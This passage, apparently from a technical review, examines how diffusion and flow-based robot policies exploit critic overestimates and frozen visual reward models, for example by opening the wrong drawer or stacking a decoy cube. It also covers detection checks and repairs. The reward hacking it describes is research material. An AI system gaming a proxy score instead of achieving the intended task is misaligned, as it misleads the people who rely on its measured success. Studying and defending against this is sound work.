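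Without the first part, the loss only trains the network to be consistent with itself, so almost all the information about which actions to take comes from the critic. On three datasets for HalfCheetah, a running robot, scores fell from 97.5, 65.0 and 52.1 to 1.5, −1.5 and 9.6, close to the score of a random policy. We can't be certain that the policy was exploiting the critic's overestimates without seeing the critic's predictions from those runs, but the loop above would produce this result.

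### Changing the critic's weight

Dong and colleagues trained a closely related policy with critic weights from 1 to 5. Increasing the weight raised return on the medium and medium-replay datasets, which contain mostly mediocre behaviour, and lowered it on the medium-expert datasets. They explain that staying close to the data helps more when the data are good.

That explanation is incomplete, because an accurate critic would not lead the policy away from good actions towards worse ones. The fall in return on the medium-expert datasets therefore points to errors in the critic or difficulties in optimising the policy. It resembles the way image models get worse with more optimisation, although the sweep shows only the achieved return, not the critic's prediction.

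The best weight varies widely between tasks. Dong and colleagues chose 0.01 for the Kitchen tasks, 0.1 for the Adroit robot hand, between 1 and 5 for locomotion, and 6.5 for AntMaze. Wang and colleagues also used a smaller weight on Adroit, where the human demonstrations cover only a narrow range of actions. A designer who used the AntMaze weight for Kitchen would set it 650 times too high by this measure, and the critic's predictions would not reliably reveal the problem.

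### Choosing a checkpoint without the simulator

The critic's value is also unreliable for deciding when to stop training, because training raises that value directly. Wang and colleagues instead use the imitation loss, which they describe as a lagging indicator of performance. They save checkpoints during training and choose the one with the second or third lowest imitation loss. Results improved when they allowed a small amount of interaction with the environment to choose the checkpoint, so the offline rule was missing some better checkpoints.

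Dong and colleagues later reran Diffusion Q-learning with its original code, using eight random seeds and averaging the last ten evaluations instead of selecting a checkpoint.

| Tasks | Checkpoint chosen by imitation loss | Average of last ten evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 88.0 | 84.4 |
| AntMaze | 69.6 | 57.1 |
| Kitchen | 69.0 | 53.9 |
| Adroit pen | 65.1 | 58.2 |

The largest drop was on the "complete" Kitchen dataset, from 84.0 to 55.0, with a standard deviation of 32 in the rerun. One would expect these gaps if policies got worse after their best checkpoint. But the two sets of results come from separate training runs, and the AntMaze datasets were different versions, so the table doesn't measure that decline directly.

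A decline in return during training can also have causes other than the critic. In *Modular Diffusion Policy Training*, Chen and Fleming (2025) trained Diffusion Q-learning and a faster variant on expert HalfCheetah data with several kinds of critic, evaluating the policies every 400 training steps. When they trained without a critic, return rose quickly to nearly the usual level and then dropped, which they call overfitting. An imitation-only run is therefore a necessary control before attributing a late fall in return to critic exploitation.

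In other runs, the quality of the critic mattered most early in training, when policies without a critic improved faster than those trained alongside an unfinished one. Policies with a pretrained, frozen critic improved faster still, and training failed completely when the critic output pure noise. Much of the benefit of pretraining disappeared if the critic kept training with the policy.

Chen and Fleming argue that joint training is unnecessary because the critic depends only on the data. This is true of some critics, but the critic in standard Diffusion Q-learning also depends on the policy, because its targets use the policy's own actions.

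They also trained the policy with one critic and chose actions with another, which was trained from a different random seed. In one case this reduced the interquartile range of the scores by 86%, so part of the variation between runs probably came from errors specific to a single critic. A second critic can also provide a held-out score, as the second scorers did for images, though two critics trained on the same data will share many of their errors.

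### Estimated value against achieved return

Dong and colleagues measured how far the critic's prediction for an initial state and action was from a diffusion policy's actual return, which they estimated by running the policy in the simulator. This is the closest match to the image studies' plots of proxy score against held-out score.

Their method adds a correction to the critic's training target:

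$$r+\gamma\min_{j}Q_{\phi'_j}(s',a')+\kappa\left(Q^\mu(s,a)-Q_{\phi'}(s,a)\right)$$

$Q^\mu$ is a second critic that estimates the return of a diffusion policy that only imitates the data. It should be more reliable than the main critic because it rarely has to evaluate off-data actions. The correction lowers the target when the main critic's value is above $Q^\mu$ and raises it when the value is below, and $\kappa$ sets the correction's strength.

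On two datasets for the walking robot, the prediction error was large at $\kappa=0$, shrank as $\kappa$ increased, then grew again when the correction became very strong. Dong and colleagues interpret this as overestimation giving way to underestimation, but they plot the absolute error, which doesn't distinguish the two.

The earlier calculation supports their interpretation. Suppose the trained policy really is better than the imitation policy by $g$, and $Q^\mu$ is accurate. The critic's overestimate of recorded actions then becomes

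$$b=\frac{\gamma\,\delta-\kappa\,g}{1+\kappa-\gamma}$$

With $\delta=0.1$, $g=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the critic overestimates by 9.9 without a correction, has zero error at $\kappa\approx0.1$ and underestimates by 0.7 at $\kappa=0.35$. A small correction removes most of the error because it stops the error from compounding, but a large one pulls the critic's estimate towards the value of the imitation policy and hides real improvements.

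Achieved return also rose and then fell as $\kappa$ increased from 0.15 to 0.95 on the locomotion tasks, and 0.35 worked well on all of them. This supports the idea that critic errors reduce return. The result isn't fully equivalent to the image curves, because $\kappa$ changes the critic's accuracy rather than how hard the policy optimises it. The missing experiment would increase the critic's weight $\eta$ and plot both predicted and achieved return.

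With the correction, scores were 3.0 points higher than in the rerun of Diffusion Q-learning on locomotion, 5.8 higher on both AntMaze and Kitchen, and 4.0 higher on Adroit. A better critic may not account for all of this gain, because Dong and colleagues also pretrained the policy and changed the number of denoising steps. Their convergence proof requires $\gamma+\kappa$ to be less than 1, a condition that the recommended $\kappa=0.35$ breaks at any usual discount factor.

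In Maze2D, Diffusion Q-learning did well when the agent received a reward at every step for being near the goal, but much worse when it received one only on arrival. The corrected version did well in both cases. When most recorded rewards are zero, the critic's values depend almost entirely on its own earlier predictions, so errors can build up with little to correct them.

A figure in Dong and colleagues' paper shows why achieved return has to be measured separately from critic value. It colours recorded actions and the trained policy's actions by critic value, and the policy's actions generally have higher values. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign of a better policy, but the policy was trained to raise those values, so the figure would look the same if the critic were wrong.

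### Weighting recorded actions

Weighted training uses the critic more cautiously. It uses the loss from reward-weighted fine-tuning, and the critic supplies the weight on each recorded action:

$$w(s,a)=\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

$V(s)$ is the value of the state, so the exponent is positive for actions that are better than usual in that state. Energy-weighted flow matching applies the same idea to the loss of a flow-matching policy.

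The critic now evaluates only recorded actions when the policy updates, so no gradient pulls the policy towards an overrated off-data action. The critic's own targets may still contain actions from the policy. Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, removes those too. It trains $V$ with an asymmetric squared error,

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\,\bigl|\rho-\mathbf 1\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\bigr|\,\bigl(Q(s,a)-V(s)\bigr)^2\right]$$

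and uses $r+\gamma V(s')$ as the target for $Q$. At $\rho=0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. As $\rho$ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best of them. The critic therefore never has to evaluate an action from outside the data, and its errors don't depend on the policy. In this respect it is like a frozen image scorer.

Weighting still favours recorded actions that the critic overrates, for instance because a lucky outcome followed them. It can also leave very little data to learn from. If the exponent's numerator is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the effective share of the dataset is $e^{-\sigma^2/\beta^2}$, which is 37% at $\beta=\sigma$ and less than 2% at $\beta=\sigma/2$. A denoiser trained on so few examples may generate actions unlike those in the dataset.

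Little evidence isolates the effect of weighting in diffusion policies. In the version Chen and Fleming describe, Efficient Diffusion Policy adds noise to a recorded action, estimates the clean action in one step, and then follows the critic's gradient at that estimate. This makes it a form of Diffusion Q-learning that takes less computation, so it doesn't isolate weighting.

Older Gaussian policies offer a rough comparison. In the results Wang and colleagues collected, TD3+BC, which adds a critic term to imitation, averaged 75.3 in locomotion and 27.3 in AntMaze. IQL, which trains its policy by weighting, averaged 77.0 and 63.0. The large difference in AntMaze favours weighting, but the two methods also train their critics differently, which may explain the gap. IQL's AntMaze result is also fragile, since it averaged only 27.2 when Dong and colleagues ran it on a later version of the datasets.

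### Drawing several candidates and keeping the best

IDQL trains a diffusion policy by imitation, without the critic, and trains the critic by IQL. It then chooses each action by best-of-$N$ selection. In principle this combines two protections, because the critic learns only from recorded actions and the policy generates only imitations of them.

A few candidates are often enough to get most of the benefit of selection. Nguyen and colleagues added selection by the critic to InsQL and tested it on the three HalfCheetah datasets. Going from one candidate to five raised the score by 3.0 points on the medium-expert data and 2.3 on the medium data. Further candidates made almost no difference, and return didn't visibly fall over the range they tested. This is a mild test of selection, because the policy had already trained on the same critic and its candidates were probably similar to one another.

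In *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested a diffusion planner in the large Maze2D maze. The planner was trained by imitation, and the critic estimated the value of the behaviour in the data. With a single candidate plan, the planner often missed the high-value routes. With 500 or 5,000 candidates, it tended to select plans that lay outside the data and whose value the critic overestimated. Ki and colleagues report that performance falls for this reason when the number of candidates, $N$, is very large.

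An imitation model can produce such plans because it doesn't imitate perfectly. Suppose one plan in 1,000 takes an impossible shortcut, and the critic overrates it enough to rank it first. The selected plan will then take an impossible shortcut about 0.5% of the time with five candidates, 39% with 500, and more than 99% with 5,000. The upper bound on KL divergence rises only from 0.8 nats with five candidates to 7.5 nats with 5,000.

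SfBC, another diffusion method, draws from the candidates with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$ instead of always taking the one with the highest $Q$. Ki and colleagues point out that this acts like a KL penalty and partly prevents the selection of overrated samples, but it adds another setting to tune.

Selection has an advantage over gradients when there are several good ways to act, or modes. Ki and colleagues cite *Diffusion-DICE* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that gradient guidance can produce poor actions in that situation. Selection can compare complete candidates from each mode without having to move between modes.

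### Which way of using the critic is most vulnerable?

The mechanisms suggest an order. Critic gradients should be the most vulnerable, because they actively search for overrated actions. Weighting should be safer, and selection with a critic trained only on recorded actions should be the safest. The benchmark scores don't follow this order. Nguyen and Yoo (2025), in *One-Step Flow Q-Learning*, give these averages for nine locomotion datasets and the four medium and large AntMaze datasets:

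| Method | Use of the critic | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDQL | Selection | 84.1 | 59.8 |
| Efficient Diffusion Policy | Gradient, one-step estimate | 82.4 | 50.2 |
| Diffusion Q-learning | Gradient through five denoising steps | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Flow Q-learning | Gradient to a one-step policy, kept close to a multi-step imitation policy | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| One-step flow Q-learning | Gradient to a one-step policy | **92.5** | **84.6** |

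One-step flow Q-learning is Nguyen and Yoo's own method. Ordinary flow matching learns the velocity at each moment, which usually changes along the path from noise to action. Their network learns the average velocity $u_\theta$ over the whole path, so it can generate an action with a single subtraction:

$$a=\varepsilon-u_\theta(\varepsilon,0,1;s)$$

The critic's loss has the same form as in Diffusion Q-learning, and the policy's loss still combines imitation with a critic term, but the gradient passes through one step instead of five. Performance in AntMaze rose by 20 points without a more cautious critic loss, which suggests that much of Diffusion Q-learning's shortfall came from the difficulty of sending gradients through the denoising chain rather than from an exploitable critic. The new policy may also have supplied better actions for the critic's targets.

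One-step flow Q-learning's advantage didn't carry over to tasks where the policy takes images as input. On one simulated manipulation task, it succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 98% for flow Q-learning. On a harder one, it succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 21%. Nguyen and Yoo suggest that errors in the critic, the policy and the image encoder reinforce one another.

Even the order of the two best-known methods depends on whose results one uses. These are the averages for the same four AntMaze tasks, though not always the same version of the datasets:

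| Source of the results | Diffusion Q-learning (gradient) | IDQL (selection) |
|---|---|---|
| Ki and colleagues | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| Nguyen and Yoo | 64.6 | 59.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 81.3 | 59.8 |
| Dong and colleagues | 49.4 | Not tested |

Reported scores for Diffusion Q-learning vary by 32 points between sources, more than the two methods differ in any row. Implementation, tuning and checkpoint choice evidently matter at least as much as how the policy uses the critic.

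Most of these methods also used settings tuned for each group of tasks, so critic gradients could be the most effective method when weighted correctly but do the most damage otherwise. The collapse of InsQL without its link to the data and the failure of the autoencoder are both consistent with this.

Learned critics helped in a small test on a physical robot. Nguyen and colleagues trained policies for a Sawyer arm on 100 recorded attempts per task, half of them successful demonstrations and half deliberately poor. They judged success from the tracked position of the object, independently of the critic. The two tasks were sweeping a cube and picking up a toy banana. Plain imitation failed every time, while Diffusion Q-learning succeeded in 60% of attempts at the first task and 90% at the second, and InsQL in 70% and 100%. The critic was evidently accurate enough to separate good recorded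 actions from bad ones.

The evidence supports only part of the proposed order. Critic gradients with little or no imitation can fail completely, and no comparable failure has appeared with selection from a few candidates. But Ki and colleagues' planner chose overrated plans even though its critic had learned only the value of recorded behaviour, so selection isn't safe at every strength. Where weighting belongs in the order is mostly a guess. Settling the order would require giving all three methods the same critic and dataset, then comparing their achieved returns at equal distances from the reference policy.

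## Fine-tuning robot policies against frozen visual reward models

In robot control, training a policy on a frozen visual reward model is the closest equivalent to fine-tuning an image generator on a fixed scorer, because the reward model is not corrected using the policy's new experience.

Luo and colleagues provide the most direct test of fine-tuning diffusion policies against frozen visual reward models. They recorded the proxy score and the true outcome for the same attempts, and repeated the training with a correct reward as a control.

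### Two tasks in which the robot can choose the wrong object

In the drawer task, the robot has to open the middle drawer, and the upper drawer is already partly open at the start. A program labels each attempt using the drawers' positions in the simulator. An attempt is a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer is open less than the 54 mm needed for success and the upper drawer has moved more than 20 mm further out. All other unsuccessful attempts are ordinary failures.

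The stacking task requires the arm to pick up a bright red cube and set it on top of a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or almost the same red, sits nearby. Stacking the decoy is a wrong-object failure. A stack counts only if the cube rests on the block, free of the gripper, for the last three control steps.

Besides Robometer, the experiments used two other frozen reward models. RoboReward-8B rates the same eight camera frames from 1 to 5. *RoboReward* (2026) also includes a robot trial that uses such ratings to steer a diffusion policy's starting noise. LIV, an older model, measures how well the last frame matches the instruction text.

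In the main experiments, PPO trained all 252 million weights of the denoiser for 40 iterations of 126 attempts each. The other experiments trained only a selector, which samples one of 24 fixed noise sequences for each attempt. The selector for the drawer task has just 24 trainable parameters, while the one for stacking also uses the first camera image.

For most of the rewards, Luo and colleagues trained several policies with different random seeds. They always evaluated the final checkpoint rather than picking an earlier one, so any late decline would appear in their results.

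### More successes and more wrong drawers

The main drawer runs started from a policy trained only by imitation, which succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives changes in percentage points over 512 simulated starts. The last column also counts successful attempts that opened the upper drawer along with the middle one.

| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-object failures | All attempts that opened the upper drawer |
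|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The published recipe subtracts a penalty for every step, adds the model's estimate of progress, and stops accumulating reward once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In the selector experiments, 89% of wrong-object failures reached that threshold, but only 73% of successes did. The completion reward is the middle drawer's final opening distance divided by 54 mm.

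Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five runs that used Robometer as the reward, and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five that used true completion. These ranges don't overlap, and three more runs with each reward gave the same pattern.

The success rate also overstates how much the policy improved. Across the eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that gain came from attempts that opened both drawers. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 points with the completion reward.

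Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different drawer layout and a policy that had already been trained on both RoboReward and Robometer. The effect was smaller but in the same direction. Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a completion reward raised success by 13.3 and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6.

In 2,560 comparisons of outcomes from the same start before and after this training, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training mostly replaced ordinary failures with the two higher-scoring outcomes, as the reweighting formula predicts for weak optimisation.

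The shortened sampler, a possible explanation specific to diffusion, does not seem to fully explain these results. Training used five denoising steps, although the policy was built for 100. When Luo and colleagues ran the trained policies with the original 100 steps, success was still 10.9 points higher than before training, and wrong-object failures were 5.0 points higher.

The failures also occurred on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a full-size copy of the simulated drawer scene and ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training. Each row covers 120 attempts, and the two rows for trained policies each combine results from three separately trained policies.

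| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so its size is uncertain. But every Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer more often than any completion policy did. Each Robometer policy made this error at least 9 times in 40 attempts, compared with at most 5 for each completion policy.

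### When success collapses

The selector experiments optimised the score much harder. These are the results for the drawer task with Robometer, before and after training:

| Run | Attempts | Mean Robometer score | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO 1 | 64 | 0.30 → 0.79 | 12 → 4 | 8 → 54 |
| GRPO 2 | 64 | 0.36 → 0.78 | 10 → 4 | 14 → 53 |
| PPO 1 | 32 | 0.41 → 0.71 | 4 → 3 | 9 → 24 |
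| PPO 2 | 32 | 0.39 → 0.81 | 11 → 2 | 4 → 28 |
| PPO 3 | 32 | 0.34 → 0.77 | 6 → 2 | 6 → 28 |

This is classic overoptimisation, and it occurred with both algorithms, although the drop in successes in two of the five runs (GRPO 2 and PPO 1) is small enough to be chance. The Robometer selectors learned to prefer the wrong noise sequences, even though the 24 available included good ones. GRPO selectors trained on true completion with the same 24 sequences reached 54 and 58 successes out of 64, with one wrong-object failure in total.

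The GRPO runs included a KL penalty towards the uniform selector, but its coefficient was only 0.04. Under the reweighting formula, a score advantage of 0.2 would multiply a sequence's odds by about 150. GRPO also divides scores by their spread within a group, which weakens the penalty further.

The selectors, which adjusted only 24 probabilities, did more damage than retraining 252 million weights, and the gain in Robometer score explains this better than the number of weights. The selectors raised the score by 0.31 to 0.49, while full training from the imitation policy raised it by about 0.12 on average.

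KL divergence would give the opposite impression. The trained selectors were about 2.1 nats from their starting point per attempt, while the fully trained policies were about 2.5 nats away per decision, or roughly 185 nats over the 75 decisions in an attempt. Most of that movement evidently didn't affect which drawer the robot opened. The selectors' KL is also measured over choices among noise sequences and the policies' over individual denoising steps, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is little guide to what is safe for another.

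Comparing runs within a single method is more useful. The table shows full-denoiser training results as percentage-point changes from each run's starting policy.

| Starting policy and reward | Iteration | KL per decision (nats) | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previously reward-trained, Robometer | 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Previously reward-trained, Robometer | 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
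| Previously reward-trained, Robometer | 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| Previously reward-trained, Robometer | 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Imitation only, Robometer | 40 | 2.46 | +10.0 | +10.2 |
| Imitation only, true completion | 40 | 2.33 | +14.5 | +1.9 |

Success and wrong-object failures both grew from the first checkpoint, so no checkpoint improved success without reward hacking. Stopping early would have reduced both. The last two rows show that policies almost equally far from the reference policy can have very different numbers of wrong-object failures.

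### Why accuracy tests miss the problem

Developers often judge a reward model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. On the imitation policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was a respectable 0.850.

Most of those failures were easy to recognise, however. Of 424 failures, 352 were ordinary ones in which little happened, and only 72 were wrong-object failures. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two comparisons:

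$$0.850\approx\frac{352}{424}\times0.914+\frac{72}{424}\times0.539$$

Robometer separated successes well from ordinary failures but barely from wrong-object failures. A model that scored every wrong-object failure above every success would still have reached 0.76 overall.

In the experiment with the previously trained policy, the reward model tended to score wrong-object failures above successes. Across all 20,992 attempts, the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.372, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts had opened the wrong drawer. The overall AUROC was still 0.813.

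To find out what Robometer was responding to, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell to about 0.01, so the model distinguishes between kinds of task. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer scored higher on average (0.75) than attempts that had opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher, by a smaller margin. Both models detect that a drawer has opened but don't reliably distinguish which one the instruction names.

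The training data may be part of the cause. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three robot reward models all scored shortcuts and poor execution too highly, which they attribute to a shortage of recorded failures. For example, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained reward models on successful or demonstrative videos, labelling later frames as closer to completion. Such videos contain few examples of visible progress on the wrong object, so they do little to train a model to check which object moved.

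Training on more failed attempts may not be enough, because Robometer's training data already included some. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

### Predicting the failures before training

According to the reweighting formula, weak optimisation makes an outcome more common when its average score is higher than that of the attempts it competes with. Luo and colleagues tested this on the stacking task. They fixed the prediction and the statistical test before training each policy.

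The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position on the table, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. With a near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one position, whichever cube was there, so the prediction depended on where the decoy was.

| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the higher-scoring position | Increase | 20% → 69% |
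| Target in the higher-scoring position, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target in the lower-scoring position, near-red and blue decoys mixed | No increase | 18% → 0% |

The mixed arrangement is the hardest test. Wrong-object stacks disappeared with both decoy colours, even though attempts with the near-red decoy, considered separately, should have got worse. The policy made one choice of position for both colours, and Robometer scored the red target so far above the blue decoy that the target's position scored higher overall.

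Success rose to 88% and 84% in the two arrangements without a predicted problem. The same reward model can therefore improve a policy or harm it depending on, for example, which of two cubes is on the left. It doesn't make much sense to approve a reward model for a task without specifying the policy and the scene.

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that developers can run before training:

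1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

In the drawer task, Robometer's scores for wrong-object failures averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts, so the check flagged it. The check needed between 120 and 512 labelled attempts per study, whereas a single training run used 5,040. It predicted the outcome correctly in all nine studies that trained the full denoiser, and seven of those predictions were made before training.

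The last step requires judgement. In the stacking arrangement that only swapped the cubes, wrong-object stacks averaged about 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so comparing the two would have raised a false alarm. Luo and colleagues instead compared wrong-object stacks only with correct stacks, which they could justify because they had studied how the policy chose a cube. A developer who hasn't done that work might pick the wrong comparison. The check also covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces.

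The formula predicts the direction of change better than its size. For Robometer training that started from the imitation policy, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For a reward based on a trained success classifier, it predicted a 33-point rise in success, about twice the actual gain.

#### Settings without more wrong-object failures

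Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 29 selector settings. These settings came from 20 training runs, with each stacking run counted once for each decoy colour.

| Task and reward model | Decoy | Settings with a clear increase |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | – | 5 of 5 |
| Drawer, LIV | – | 0 of 6 |
| Stacking, Robometer | Near-red | 2 of 5 |
| Stacking, Robometer | Blue | 0 of 5 |
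| Stacking, LIV | Near-red | 0 of 4 |
| Stacking, LIV | Blue | 4 of 4 |

The robot didn't start opening the wrong drawer when fine-tuned against LIV, but in four of the six runs the LIV score rose clearly without the robot getting better at the task. Successes in those runs changed by between −7 and +2 out of 64.

With LIV as the reward for stacking with a blue decoy, successes fell by 13 to 21 out of 64 in all four runs. Selectors trained on true success stacked far more target cubes, but their LIV scores fell.

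Across the 26 settings where the reweighting formula applies, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures. This strongly supports the mechanism, but the predictions were not made entirely in advance, because Luo and colleagues set the strength of optimisation in the formula to match the score gain measured after training.

### Changing the reward

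Training a separate success classifier, or verifier, worked well. The drawer verifier is a simple classifier that uses the policy's own camera features. It learned from 384 attempts with labels from the simulator, including attempts by policies that had been optimised against earlier rewards. These are the changes after training the previously reward-trained policy:

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
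|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Verifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × verifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Robometer made no measurable contribution once the verifier was available, so the verifier largely replaced the reward model rather than repairing it. The verifier also needed hundreds of labelled attempts at this task, and the main reason to use a general reward model is to avoid such labelling.

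The other repair needs no outcome labels. After an attempt, a program restores the simulator to each of the eight moments that Robometer scores. It returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named objects as they were at that moment, and renders the image again. If the robot pulled the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name it, Robometer receives images in which that drawer never moved.

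On the imitation policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and barely changed the average score of successes. Training on the new score raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost exactly the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where training on Robometer had led the policy to stack the decoy, success rose from 19% to 82% and the policy no longer stacked the wrong object. On the physical robot, the retrained drawer policies succeeded about as often as the Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2%.

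Luo and colleagues also re-rendered the stacking images without moving anything back. By the end of training, the policies stacked the wrong object in 47 to 91 of 128 attempts, so the method depends on the reset. These controls also show that training the full denoiser can nearly eliminate correct stacks, which fell from 24 to 1 in two of the three runs but rose to 29 in the third.

Two simpler repairs failed. Giving no reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved more than 1 mm reduced drawer successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because nearly all successful attempts nudged another drawer slightly. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction ranked most wrong-object failures above successes, because Robometer confuses the two instructions.

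Re-rendering needs a simulator that can restore earlier states, so it can't be applied directly to training on a physical robot. It also erases every side effect on objects the instruction doesn't name, so a robot that opened the correct drawer but knocked a glass off the cabinet would get full reward.

### Whether diffusion makes the hacking worse

Every policy in these experiments, including those in the appendices, was a diffusion policy. Without a Gaussian or other type of policy for comparison, the results don't show whether diffusion makes reward hacking worse or milder.

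The mechanism doesn't depend on denoising, because the reweighting formula uses only the scores and how often the reference policy produces each outcome. The drawer selector would have learned the same preferences over any 24 fixed behaviours with those scores.

Diffusion could still contribute to reward hacking, though this is speculative. Its ability to represent several ways of acting, usually an advantage, may also preserve behaviour that a faulty reward model later scores highly. The stacking policy learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it retained both behaviours. A policy that averaged them might have stacked neither cube, leaving less decoy stacking for fine-tuning to amplify.

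Those demonstrations also limit how far the stacking result generalises, because the experimenters put the wrong behaviour into the training data. Both tasks also used small, task-specific policies that started with low success rates. Under weak optimisation, the formula predicts less hacking for a policy that already succeeds most of the time.

### Other policies trained on frozen learned rewards

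Wu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a general-purpose flow-matching policy that follows language instructions. They ran PPO for 30 iterations on simulated manipulation tasks and used the simulator to measure success.

| Reward | Success after training |
|---|---|
| No reward training | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward-8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer-4B | 57.4% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 58.9% |
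| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

Success fell slightly with two of the learned rewards, but the differences are too small to establish overoptimisation. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per reward, results varied by 1 to 3 points between evaluation seeds, and even the correct reward added only 5 points. They also didn't count wrong-object failures.

The progress model separated successes from failures better on the trained policy's attempts than on the original policy's, with an AUROC of 0.950 against 0.874. This is mildly encouraging, because exploitation would normally make a reward model less accurate. However, the drawer experiments show why an overall AUROC can't establish whether the policy is exploiting the reward model.

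They found a much larger effect on physical robots. They collected 60 attempts per task, scored them, and retrained the policy by imitation on the attempts with high scores, a simple form of reward-weighted fine-tuning. They don't name the type of policy used on the robots. With scores from a general vision-language model, success at opening a drawer fell from 46.7% to 18.3%, and success at stacking a can on a cube fell from 43.3% to 31.7%. Retraining on the same attempts with scores from their specialised model raised success on both tasks. A single round of weighting with poor scores can therefore substantially reduce success. However, the general model's scores raised success at pulling a tissue from a box from 8.3% to 95.0%.

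A learned reward can also cause harm by omitting part of the goal. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward on 1,024 human comparisons and used PPO to tune a diffusion policy that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The reward measured only whether the robot kept out of one corner of the workspace, as people preferred, and not whether it completed the task. With a suitable KL penalty, success fell from 98% to 90%, partly because the robot had to take a longer route. With a weak penalty, the policy followed the preference more closely but became much worse at the task. Success rose when the preference was for neater stacks of blocks, which also helped with the task.

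Training on a frozen learned reward can also improve a policy's success on a physical robot. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained three flow-based policies on attempts generated by a learned video model, and a frozen vision-language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. After 100 updates per task, average success on a physical robot arm rose by 24.6 to 30.0 points, depending on the policy. These figures compare each policy only before and after training, so they can't show whether success would have fallen with further optimisation.

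## Fine-tuning with the simulator's own task reward

A simulator's completion signal is computed directly from the simulator's state, so it can't score the wrong drawer as highly as the right one, as a learned reward model can. If a policy trained on that signal still goes wrong, the cause must be the optimiser, the simulated physics or something the designer wanted that the reward leaves out.

### Two nested decision processes

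The best-known method of this kind is Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization, or DPPO, by Ren and colleagues. As described earlier, it nests the denoising decisions within the robot's own sequence of decisions. In the update, the denoising step at noise level $k$ of chunk $t$ gets the weight

$$W_{t,k}=\gamma_d^{\,k}\,\bigl(G_t-V(O_t)\bigr)$$

$G_t$ is the discounted reward the robot went on to collect, $V(O_t)$ is a learned prediction of that reward from the observation alone, and $\gamma_d$ is a number up to 1 that gives noisier steps less influence.

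So DPPO does contain a learned score, but errors in it do little harm. $V$ is the same whichever chunk $A$ the policy $\pi$ picks, and subtracting such a quantity leaves the expected update unchanged:

$$\mathbb E_{A\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\pi(A\mid O)\;V(O)\right]=V(O)\,\nabla\!\int\!\pi(A\mid O)\,dA=V(O)\,\nabla 1=0$$

A bad $V$ makes the updates noisier without favouring particular actions. In practice, Ren and colleagues replace $G_t$ with an estimate that mixes in later values of $V$, which brings back a small bias. They also tried estimating the value of actions instead, which gave higher rewards on a simulated hopping robot but worse results on harder tasks.

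The policy explores through the denoiser's randomness. Ren and colleagues keep the noise above a minimum, because on one manipulation task the policy collapsed when the minimum was too low. They suspect the policy was "over-optimizing" a narrow set of collected attempts. The reward was correct and fell along with performance, so this isn't overoptimisation as defined here.

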